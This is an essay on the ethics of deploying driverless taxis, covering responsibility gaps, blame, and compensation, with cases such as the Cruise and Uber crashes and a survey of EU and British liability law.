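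Philosophers often discuss this distinction using a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, but many would turn it onto a side track where it would kill one worker. Pushing the man would use him as a tool, because his body would stop the trolley. Launching the taxis doesn't use their victims in this way, because the taxis would save just as many people if they killed no one. The launch is also easier to justify than turning the trolley. The worker was safe until someone pulled the switch, whereas the taxis' victims were already at risk from human drivers, and the launch made each of them safer.

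When a company's self-driving taxi kills a cyclist, the company's software is driving the car on a trip the company sold, so it is hard to say that the company only let her die. The company therefore cannot fairly claim that it kills no one and only changes who is at risk, as a city that gives the taxis a permit could.

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers a driverless car that can either continue into five pedestrians or swerve into one. She argues that driverless cars differ from people in ways that affect both how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies and how much it matters. One difference may be that somebody wrote the car's software in advance. The car is following the company's instructions whether it continues or swerves, so it would be odd to say that the company merely allowed the harm.

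Even if the company does kill people, its launch can still be justified. Suppose the taxis kill 20 people and save a different 100. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if causing a death were more than five times as bad as failing to prevent one. If the taxis were only 10% safer than human drivers, they would kill 90 people and save 100, and the harm would outweigh the benefit if causing a death were more than about 1.1 times as bad. The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them is therefore a much stronger objection to the slightly safer cars in RAND's argument than to a fleet that prevents most deaths.

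Counting every death equally also ignores how people came to be in danger. Kauppinen warns that driverless cars could save many lives but "not necessarily save the right lives". He imagines three men racing home from a party who jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can save them only by hitting a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, because the three men created the danger. A car programmed to minimise deaths would swerve, and it probably couldn't distinguish these men from three marathon runners who had followed a misleading sign onto the road and so were not responsible for the danger.

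The difference between reckless and innocent victims could change the result for a fleet that is only moderately safer than human drivers. Suppose 40 of the 100 people whom human drivers would have killed had recklessly endangered themselves, while everyone the taxis killed was innocent. A fleet that killed 20 people would still reduce innocent deaths from 60 to 20. A fleet that killed 70 would reduce total deaths from 100 to 70 but increase innocent deaths from 60 to 70. Kauppinen does not think this is a reason to ban driverless cars. He accepts that some injustice may be worth accepting if the benefits are large and such cases are rare, but he wants people to take it into account.

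### Infringed and violated rights

A cyclist still has a right not to be killed even if a launch saves other people. The philosopher Judith Thomson distinguished between infringing a right and violating it. As Simpson and Müller explain, someone infringes your right by failing to give you what you have a claim to, and violates it only if they also ought not to have done so. If turning the trolley is permissible, it infringes the worker's right to life but does not violate it.

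If a taxi kills a cyclist because of a fault that the company knew about and could easily have fixed, the company has violated her right. If the company had met both conditions and the crash was part of the residual harm, the company has only infringed her right. In Kauppinen's view, it may not have infringed her right at all if she recklessly rode into the taxi's path, because people who create a danger can lose their right not to be harmed by it.

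Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that no benefit to others, however large, can justify violating someone's fundamental rights. Kauppinen objects that a strict version of this principle would keep driverless cars off the road until they could tell reckless people from innocent ones. Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it provides a reply. If the cars make innocent people safer overall and nobody can yet build better ones, a car that hits an innocent person infringes that person's right without violating it.

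But a death counts as an infringement only if the launch was already justified, so calling it one cannot show that the launch was permissible. The company still has to show that it lowered people's risk as far as it reasonably could.

Someone might argue that a careful company infringes no right, because people have a right only against unreasonable risks. This view is simpler, and it fits how most people think about careful drivers. But it makes it harder to explain why the company owes the cyclist's family more than a sympathetic stranger does.

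### What the company still owes

Endörfer tests the ex ante view on Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone who suffers such an injury, or they could pay 50 cents to each person under the flight paths and nothing more. If each person's chance of injury is one in a million, both options are worth 50 cents per person in advance. An ex ante theorist seems to have no reason to prefer the first, but it would be callous to tell Jeb that he had already received his 50 cents.

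An obvious reply is that people fear being left with nothing, so the first promise is worth more to them. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger payment in advance would offset the fear, and Jeb would still be left with almost nothing. Another reply is that we have a general duty to help people who are badly hurt. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, it is still callous. If it requires enough help to make up for the lost arm, the ex post view would allow air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of forbidding less.

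The second half of the dilemma is less serious for driverless taxis, because some of their victims will die and no help can make up for that. An ex ante theorist can therefore accept a generous duty to the injured and still disagree with the ex post view about deaths. But Endörfer has shown that a good justification for the launch does not determine what the company owes after a crash.

A "moral remainder" is what someone still owes after acting permissibly. Philosophers disagree about whether it shows that the act was wrong after all. Some use "compensation" only for what a wrongdoer owes. On that usage, if the company must compensate the cyclist, it must have wronged her. Endörfer uses the word more broadly, for whatever we owe people harmed by a risky practice, whether or not anyone did wrong. Simpson and Müller hold that a company may be justified in selling a valuable drug and still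 owe compensation to patients the drug harms. Thomson's distinction supports the broader use. The cyclist had a claim that the company did not meet, and the company's good reasons for launching explain why it acted permissibly but do not show that it owes her nothing.

Her family can expect an explanation, especially since the company has the recordings and software logs and they do not. They can also expect an apology. The company should investigate before claiming to be blameless. If it did nothing wrong, it should not pretend otherwise, but it can acknowledge that its car killed her and that her death matters. Money can pay for an injured person's care or support a dead person's children, although who should provide it is a separate question.

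The company must also fix the cause of the crash if it reasonably can. The second condition requires the risk to be as low as is feasible, and it no longer is once a crash has revealed a fault that engineers could correct. If the company keeps running the taxis unchanged and another cyclist dies in the same way, it has violated the second cyclist's right, even if it only infringed the first one's.

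## Who is to blame when a well-tested system kills?

Suppose one of the taxis kills a cyclist, and investigators find that the company hid no reports and skipped no tests. The company owes her family an explanation, but it is less clear that anybody deserves blame. If a person had been driving, the family would at least know whose conduct to examine. But dozens of engineers wrote the taxi's software, none of them fully understands the training process that shaped its behaviour, and the directors who approved the launch were not at the scene.

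### Machines that nobody fully controls

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who had control. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer could have expected that.

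Matthias thinks machines that learn are different, because nobody has enough control over them to be responsible for what they do. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. If the lift uses a neural network, nobody can read off what it has learned, and if it learns by trial and error, it has to make some errors. Matthias also thinks society cannot manage without such machines, so he expects this gap in responsibility to widen.

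He argues that good test results do not close the responsibility gap. Even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum, errors are still possible, and the question of who is responsible for them remains. He is right that a crash rate doesn't establish who should answer for the cyclist's death.

But even if the company did not control that particular turn, it decided whether to launch, on which streets, with how many cars, and when to release new software. If the taxi's software changes only when the company updates it, engineers can also test each version before it reaches the street, which they cannot do with a lift that keeps rewriting its own software. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning people of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main one for a company deciding whether to deploy a machine.

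### The designer, the commander and the machine

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does this knowingly and for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whom a court could try instead, and argues that each candidate has a good defence.

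The designers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience will make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

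The next candidate is the commander. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and armed forces would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. But a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choice.

The last candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and that we can punish only those who can suffer. Destroying the aircraft might satisfy the victims' relatives, but it would not be a punishment if the aircraft could not suffer. If it could suffer as people do, it would be a moral person, and there would be no moral advantage in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

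Sparrow goes further and infers that armies should not use such weapons. His argument that nobody is responsible depends on the machine being more than a tool but less than a moral agent. He allows that if a weapon is autonomous only in that people cannot always predict what it will do, it may be similar enough to artillery for the commander to be responsible. The taxi is much more like that kind of weapon. It decides when to brake, but it has no goals beyond those its makers gave it and no reasons of its own for hitting a cyclist.

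### Child soldiers, a bridge and a malaria drug

Sparrow compares his imagined weapon to a child soldier, who can act alone but is too immature to be responsible. Simpson and Müller think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. They accept that children can create a responsibility gap. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants were responsible for what those children did.

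Adults who give children a task that needs skill and moral judgement are responsible for the results, even if the task is legitimate. Simpson and Müller likewise argue that someone who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. A company that sends out a self-driving taxi before it can drive properly therefore can't use the taxi's autonomy as a defence.

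But the taxi in the example passed its tests, so the company needs to know what it owes when a machine that passed them fails. Simpson and Müller answer this with a tolerance level, which is how reliable an engineered system has to be. It depends on how valuable the system is, what greater reliability would cost, how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer it. For example, a bridge's tolerance level might require it to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and survive a moderate earthquake.

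If a bridge collapses under conditions it should have survived, someone is responsible. It may be the engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, and probably also the inspector who failed to notice. If it collapses because a driver ignored the weight limit and took a 7-ton truck across, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it stronger would have done more good elsewhere.

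A single case cannot show whether a drug is reliable enough. Mefloquine prevents malaria but makes some people hallucinate. Suppose the acceptable limit is one patient in 1,000. If eight of 5,000 patients hallucinate, that is three more than expected at the limit, but a drug exactly at the limit would produce eight or more cases about 13% of the time. Simpson and Müller hold the drug company responsible for the harm because it knowingly sells a product that will hurt some patients. But if the drug is worth having and the company has done everything required, it does not deserve blame.

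They call this a blameworthiness gap and don't consider it a scandal. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, points out that we expect "due care" from people who build bridges or make drugs, but don't require that nobody ever dies.

Blame depends partly on whether the taxi is more like the bridge or the drug. Suppose the standard allows one serious injury per two million miles, and the fleet seriously injures eight people in 20 million miles, two fewer than the limit. If taxis are like drugs, all eight injuries seem acceptable. But one of them may have happened because a taxi ran a red light in clear weather. If taxis are like bridges, someone has to answer for that injury, because the taxi failed in conditions it was supposed to handle. The bridge is the better model for this crash, because engineers can often trace a crash to a particular fault and fix it.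 An acceptable rate should cover only the harm that would remain if the company had removed every fault it could have found.

### Can a regulator settle what morality requires?

Simpson and Müller argue that nobody is blameworthy for a failure beyond the tolerance level, because nobody deserves blame for failing to do something they weren't required to do. This is true, but only because they define the level as the reliability that morality requires. The hard part is deciding how much reliability that is. A company might want to leave this decision to the regulator and say that nobody is to blame because the taxi met every condition of its permit.

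A legal safety standard may be lower than morality requires. Simpson and Müller think an engineer who builds a bridge to such a standard may be exempt from blame if he had no good reason to know it was inadequate. The public is then responsible, since public authorities set the standard. A taxi company can rarely use this excuse, because it knows much more about its cars than the regulator does.

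An official approval can mean little when the regulator depends on the company for evidence, and a company can't excuse itself by citing a judgement that it helped to distort. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

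The law can also require more than morality does. A legislature might make companies liable for every failure, even an unavoidable one, and Simpson and Müller accept that the incentive could save many lives. A company that had to pay under such a law would not necessarily have done anything wrong.

A regulator's safety threshold still matters, because people reasonably disagree about how safe a driverless taxi should be, and a public authority has a better claim to decide than directors who profit from the answer. If a company told the authority everything it knew and then met a carefully chosen threshold, that is good evidence that it took due care. But many companies have no numerical threshold to cite, since neither California's rules nor Britain's draft principles set one.

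### What passing the tests shows about blame

Good test results can rebut an accusation of negligence if the tests covered the streets where the taxis drive and the hazards a careful engineer would have considered. But because of those same results, the directors cannot say that they did not expect anyone to die.

The citywide fleet in the earlier example would drive about 950 million miles. If it is 80% safer than human drivers, it will kill 2.4 people on average, with a 91% chance of killing at least one. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime, with an average driver's risk per mile, has less than a 1% chance of killing anyone. The fleet's directors can't truthfully say they never expected a death, as that driver could, even though their taxis are five times safer per mile.

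This does not by itself make the directors more blameworthy than the driver. If 1,000 small companies each ran a thousandth of the fleet, each would have only about a 0.24% chance of killing someone, but just as many people would die. It would be odd if dividing up the fleet made everyone involved less blameworthy.

Foresight changes what the directors can say in their defence. A driver who hits a child she could not have seen has an excuse, but the directors need a justification. They must admit that they expected some deaths and show that the launch was still fair to the people it endangered. If that justification fails, thorough testing makes their position worse, because it shows that they knew the danger. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls an engineer reckless if she knows that her vehicle is likely to injure bystanders and sends it out anyway.

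A company can't avoid this problem by testing less. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies to Sparrow by pointing out that military commanders are responsible for what they should have known, as well as what they knew. This standard is named after Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops in the Second World War.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and the murder of her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His plain guilt did not make his superiors any less guilty of leaving him on duty. Schieman admits that it may be unfair to hold commanders to such a demanding standard, and replies "so much the worse for fairness". That goes too far if a commander had no way of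 knowing, but Green's superiors had plenty of warning, as would directors whose engineers had reported that the taxi misjudged bicycles.

### Is there really a gap?

Königs doubts that autonomy creates a responsibility gap. Someone who uses an autonomous machine carelessly or maliciously is still to blame for the harm, so a gap could arise only when people have been careful. But careful people are not to blame when an ordinary machine hurts someone either. Showing that autonomy creates a gap would require an example of conduct that deserves blame when an ordinary machine causes the harm but not when an autonomous one does, and Königs thinks nobody has given one. One of Matthias's own examples supports Königs. In it, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and drives it into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Matthias agrees that nobody is responsible,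 even though the example doesn't depend on the vehicle being able to learn.

A defender of the gap could reply that the taxi replaces a driver, not an ordinary machine. A human driver who kills a cyclist by misjudging her speed is often at fault. If the taxi makes the same mistake, no single person may have been careless. Replacing drivers with software could therefore reduce the share of road deaths for which somebody deserves blame. That would be a real change, but there is little reason to regret it, since much of it would come from having fewer drunk and distracted drivers.

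Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap, because he thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new machines. Königs allows that gaps might exist but thinks they would not matter much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody.

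Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means answerable, or obliged to explain one's conduct to the people it affected. He thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen what happened, so his notion is broader than the one Porter and colleagues use.

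Kiener uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. When a driverless lorry kills someone, the software engineers, the testers, the officials who checked its compliance and the designers of its warning signals may all owe the same kind of answer.

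This argument convincingly shows that people are answerable, but not that anyone deserves blame, so Simpson and Müller's blameworthiness gap remains. As Kiener recognises, making so many people answerable also lets each of them send the cyclist's family to someone else. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can solve a similar problem through the chain of command. A taxi company could do the same by recording, before the launch, who has authority over each safety decision and who will meet the family after a death.

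Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable simply by saying so, much as they give consent, even after the harm has happened. A director who promises to answer personally for every serious crash gives the public something useful. But she can't make herself blameworthy by announcing it, and if she accepted the blame for a fault that someone else had concealed, she would mislead the victim's family.

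Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or harms someone, and making them can weigh on a person for years. Delegating such choices to a machine could spare people that burden. This would benefit someone like Williams's lorry driver, who would no longer have to live with having killed a child. Sparing the directors is much less attractive, because they had months to think and could have decided differently, and everyone else is probably safer if the prospect of a death weighs on them.

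### Duties that continue after the launch

A company may be blameless when it launches and still deserve blame for what it does next. It has to keep looking for signs that the cars are more dangerous than they appeared in testing, including crashes, near misses and blocked ambulances. It has to tell regulators and the public what it finds, promptly and completely, because they can't easily find out for themselves. If the evidence no longer supports the launch, it has to restrict the service or withdraw it.

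People can often restrict a machine even when nobody can control its individual choices. Schieman describes Captor, an American naval mine that listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo when it detected one. Nobody approved each shot, but commanders decided where and when to use the mines, so they were responsible for keeping the mines away from civilian ships. Likewise, a driverless taxi company that discovers its cars have a problem with cyclists at dusk can take them off the road before sunset.

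None of this works unless bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that people in the organisation usually knew about the danger behind a major disaster and failed to deal with it, even though such disasters often look like freak accidents. They describe workplaces where nobody wants to hear bad news and everyone is always in a rush, and they think these conditions are common in the technology industry.

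The crash involving a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how blame can shift during a crash. The human driver who knocked a woman into the taxi's path was mainly to blame for the first impact. The taxi then dragged her underneath it because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but a person trapped under a car is a foreseeable hazard, and it is fair to ask why Cruise's engineers had not prepared for it better.

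Cruise's conduct afterwards is much easier to judge. Its staff showed officials a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems had sometimes kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise kept its cars on the road for about three weeks, until California suspended its driverless permits, and then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Zipper reports that the injured woman received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

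People at Cruise wrote that report, and the car's autonomy does not affect whether they were to blame for it. The omission also mattered for safety, because an official who did not know about the dragging could not judge whether the other cars should stay on the road. Those cars ran the same software and might have dragged someone else.

### How blame falls on the nearest person

When it is hard to see who is responsible for a machine's mistake, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

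Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe is often cited as an example, though an imperfect one. The safety driver deserved some blame, because she was looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, more than five seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to expect one away from a crossing. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. It had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it did too little to check that the remaining person was paying attention. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who received three years' probation.

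It is hard to keep paying attention to a machine that rarely needs help. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, and doubt that an idle person could stay alert for something that happens once in 2 million kilometres. A full-time safety driver who covered about 80,000 kilometres a year would wait about 25 years for such an accident. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene as long as it reduces crashes. But if people typically can't intervene in time, the two consider publicly blaming someone for failing to do so a form of defamation.

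Once a taxi is in ordinary service, the nearest person may be a remote assistant looking after several cars. Sparrow foresaw a version of this problem when he described fighter pilots who decide whether to fire by looking at icons, after an AI has already decided which icons represent enemies. The pilot makes the final decision, but it may depend entirely on information the pilot has no time to check.

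In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a person in this position feels. They analysed results from 274 people, each of whom supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. A sound alerted the participant, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or blocked all but four, two or one as unsafe. The AI always left the right action available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

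People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people in the other groups. They also felt they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the outcome. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they thought the AI's developer was. The analysis did find a difference between the groups with one option and six in how responsible they thought the AI itself was, although Faas and colleagues say in their summary that these views did not change.

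People with one option also chose faster and crashed less often, which is unsurprising because the AI had chosen for them. But people with two options did no better than people with six, so the AI's help improved safety only when it left the human with no real choice. Participants could always reject every action, but this would not have saved the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

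Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. They also warn against offering "pseudo-choices" that make no difference. The last flight makes this warning more important than they suggest. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet soon afterwards people with two or more useless options felt more responsible than people with one. Earlier crashes may have influenced their answers, but it seems that the mere appearance of a choice can make someone feel responsible.

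The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone crashed, so professionals might respond differently. The study also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. If a company gave its remote assistants two buttons and neither could have helped, the assistants might still readily accept the blame, but the company would deserve most of it. Faas and colleagues did not ask participants about the company operating the drone.

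## Is deployment acceptable if no one can be blamed, and who should pay?

If a taxi company has done everything required of it and one of its cars still kills a cyclist, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Sparrow thought this was a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. Other philosophers reply that some person is always responsible, or that a machine is no harder to hold to account than a large institution. In 2023, the philosopher Linda Eggert pointed out that both sides assume that nobody may deploy a machine that could kill people unless someone can be accountable when it does.

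### Fewer deaths, or deaths that someone answers for

Eggert agrees that accountability matters. She thinks putting wrongs right is valuable in itself, and that it is better for the person responsible to do it than for someone else to do it just because they can afford to. If using machines means that the person responsible can put right fewer harms, that is some reason not to deploy them. A critic might compare this to selling indulgences, as if a company could buy permission to hurt people by promising to pay them afterwards. Eggert replies that compensation improves the aftermath of a harm without making the harm more permissible.

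But the same machines may also prevent deaths. Suppose a city can keep its human drivers, who kill 100 people a year and face trial when they are at fault, or replace them with autonomous taxis that kill 20 people a year, with nobody responsible for those deaths. Eggert thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer the greater harm just so that someone would clearly owe amends for it. She argues that this would treat people as means, as if they existed to pay or receive compensation. She also argues that it would be incoherent, because whether a harm is wrongful matters because people have a right not to be harmed, and it makes no sense to let more people be harmed so that more of the harm is wrongful.

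The second reason is convincing, but the first seems overstated, because city officials who kept drivers for the sake of accountability would not need anyone to get hurt and would be glad if nobody did.

Eggert thinks preventing harm has to come first, but she leaves open how much accountability should count and says its weight may vary from case to case. If two fleets were equally safe and only one company kept the recordings that show what went wrong in a crash, regulators could reasonably prefer that company's fleet. Better accountability can't plausibly justify 80 extra deaths a year, though. A company also seldom has to choose between safety and accountability, since it can keep good records and name the people in charge without making its taxis more dangerous.

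### Which victims lose?

Human driving also causes many deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Suppose drivers are to blame for 60 of the 100 deaths in the example, so 40 families have nobody to blame. If the taxis kill 20 people and nobody deserves blame for any of those deaths, the number of such families falls to 20. But if the taxis are only 10% safer than human drivers and again nobody deserves blame, the number rises to 90. In this example, a fleet has to prevent at least 60% of deaths to be sure of not increasing the number.

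A court can punish a drunk driver, and he can admit to his victim's family that he did wrong and apologise for it. The families of the 20 still can't have this, because no court can fairly punish people who did nothing wrong, and the company's directors can't sincerely confess to a wrong they didn't commit.

Compensation, however, doesn't depend on blame. Eggert lists several other reasons why someone might owe it, such as having caused the harm or having benefited from an injustice. When a wrongdoer dies before paying, for example, the victim may still have a claim that other people should meet. Eggert also rejects comparing someone hit by a driverless car to someone struck by lightning, who is unlucky but not wronged. The cyclist had a right not to be hit, and a company chose to put the taxi on her street.

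The company also profits from the taxis, which seems another good reason for it to pay. Eggert notes, however, that people usually owe money for a benefit only if the benefit was unjust, and the launch may have been justified because it made everyone safer. But the company's owners get a profit and its passengers get a trip, in addition to any improvement in safety, so it is fair to expect them to bear the cost of the injuries that come with those benefits.

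Some victims may find it easier to get compensation from a taxi company than from a driver, who can flee or have no insurance and no savings. The company has recordings, an address and usually money. How much this helps depends on what the victim has to prove.

### One pedestrian and five ways to pay her

Suppose one of the taxis hits a woman on a crossing and breaks her hip, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $300,000. Investigators might find that engineers had ignored a known fault in the braking software, that careful testing had missed a fault, or that there was no fault and the taxi had skidded on ice that no existing sensor could have detected. The table shows who would bear her loss in each case under five systems.

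| System | Known fault ignored | Fault that careful testing missed | Ice and no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company | The pedestrian | The pedestrian |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer | The pedestrian |
| Strict liability | The company | The company | The company |
| Tax or insurance on users | All users, unless they can recover it from the company | All users | All users |
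| Pooled fund | The industry, at least at first | The industry | The industry |

Under negligence law, a person injured in a crash has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Most of the evidence is in the logs of the company that deployed the system. Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, expect courts to struggle with whether an algorithm behaved reasonably. The case could take years, and the injured person has to pay the hospital in the meantime. The company has an incentive to take the precautions a court would expect, but it saves no money by preventing crashes for which no court would find it negligent.

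Product liability focuses on the car rather than the engineers' conduct. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations* describes three arguments an American victim might use: that the design was defective, perhaps because the software failed to predict what pedestrians would do; that a part such as a sensor was faulty; or that the company didn't warn adequately about the car's limits. Courts increasingly treat the driving system as a product like brakes or airbags. This gives the manufacturer more reason to look for hidden faults, because it may have to pay for them even if its testing was careful. But the pedestrian still needs experts to prove the defect, so she may wait just as long.

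Under strict liability, she only has to show that the taxi injured her and how much the injury cost her. If nobody disputes the amount, she could have the money within months. The company pays for every injury its taxis cause, so it gains from any improvement that costs less than the injuries it prevents, including improvements that only its own engineers know are possible. It also has a reason to cut unnecessary driving, such as sending empty taxis around the city.

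Strict liability could make a safer service more expensive than a more dangerous one. Suppose human drivers cause ten injuries and pay for the six that were their fault. A fleet that is 20% safer causes eight injuries but pays for all of them, so its bill is a third higher. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit manufacturers' liability so that such costs don't hold back safer cars. They would not protect a company like Ford, which sold the Pinto knowing it had major safety defects and judged them too expensive to fix. They also recognise that ending liability altogether would remove a reason to make the cars safer. The case for a limit is much weaker for a fleet that causes 80% fewer injuries, because it would pay for two injuries while human drivers paid for six.

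Another possibility is to make the cars' users pay. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding each user responsible for crashes during their own trips, because a user whose car hits someone has done nothing that other users don't do and was simply unlucky.

A defender might answer that we already blame people partly for their luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that a driver who went slightly too fast deserved far more blame if a child ran out and died, but that such bad luck did not make a driver who had done nothing wrong blameworthy. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is without fault, since everyone who uses a car knowingly puts other people at some risk. They find it absurd that luck should greatly affect the blame a driver deserves for a slight lapse but have no effect if the driver has behaved perfectly.

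They would instead divide the cost among all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on how far each person travels. The pedestrian could get her money quickly if the scheme paid regardless of fault. A flat tax would give manufacturers little reason to improve their cars, but insurers could charge more for dangerous models. In a robotaxi service, the company would buy the insurance and passengers would pay for it through their fares, so the result would be close to strict liability.

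### What European and British law provide

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to adopt new product liability rules for products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they undergo a substantial modification or update, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). That exception could matter a great deal for cars whose software keeps changing.

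The directive treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. A taxi isn't defective just because a rival's taxi or a later update is safer.

The pedestrian still has to prove a defect, her loss and the link between them, but the directive makes this much easier. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the taxi was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and she can show that one is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

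If several companies are liable, an injured person can recover the full amount from one of them and leave them to divide the cost, so she doesn't have to work out whether the carmaker or a software supplier was responsible. A manufacturer that controls the updates also can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the fault after the car went on sale.

The company can still avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the fault given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This is harder than showing that its own engineers were careful. But this defence can leave a victim uncompensated in some cases where nobody deserves blame. The directive also doesn't help her if the taxi skidded on ice and had no defect, although national law may give her another claim.

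Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* gives her more protection. If an officially listed automated vehicle causes or helps cause an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries. The pedestrian doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, though she gets less if she was partly at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable to her, such as the manufacturer. If nobody else is liable, as in the skid on ice, the insurer bears the cost and can pass it on through premiums.

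This is close to the compulsory insurance that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin recommend. It also gives a taxi company a reason to prevent even crashes that are nobody's fault, as long as its premiums reflect its own record. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that this system has been in force since 2021 and will continue under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

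Under the 2024 Act, every approved vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. A driverless taxi will also need a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* says that this operator remains ultimately responsible for that oversight even if it pays other companies to do some of it. In a private car that only drives itself for part of a journey, the person in the driver's seat has immunity from offences arising from how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car properly asks that person to take over and the time allowed runs out.

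The Act also keeps punishment for people who have done something wrong. Giving false or misleading information about a vehicle's safety is an offence, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured. Each company may have to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides and who can also be prosecuted. A company that hid details of a crash, as Cruise did, could therefore be punished in Britain even if the crash was nobody's fault.

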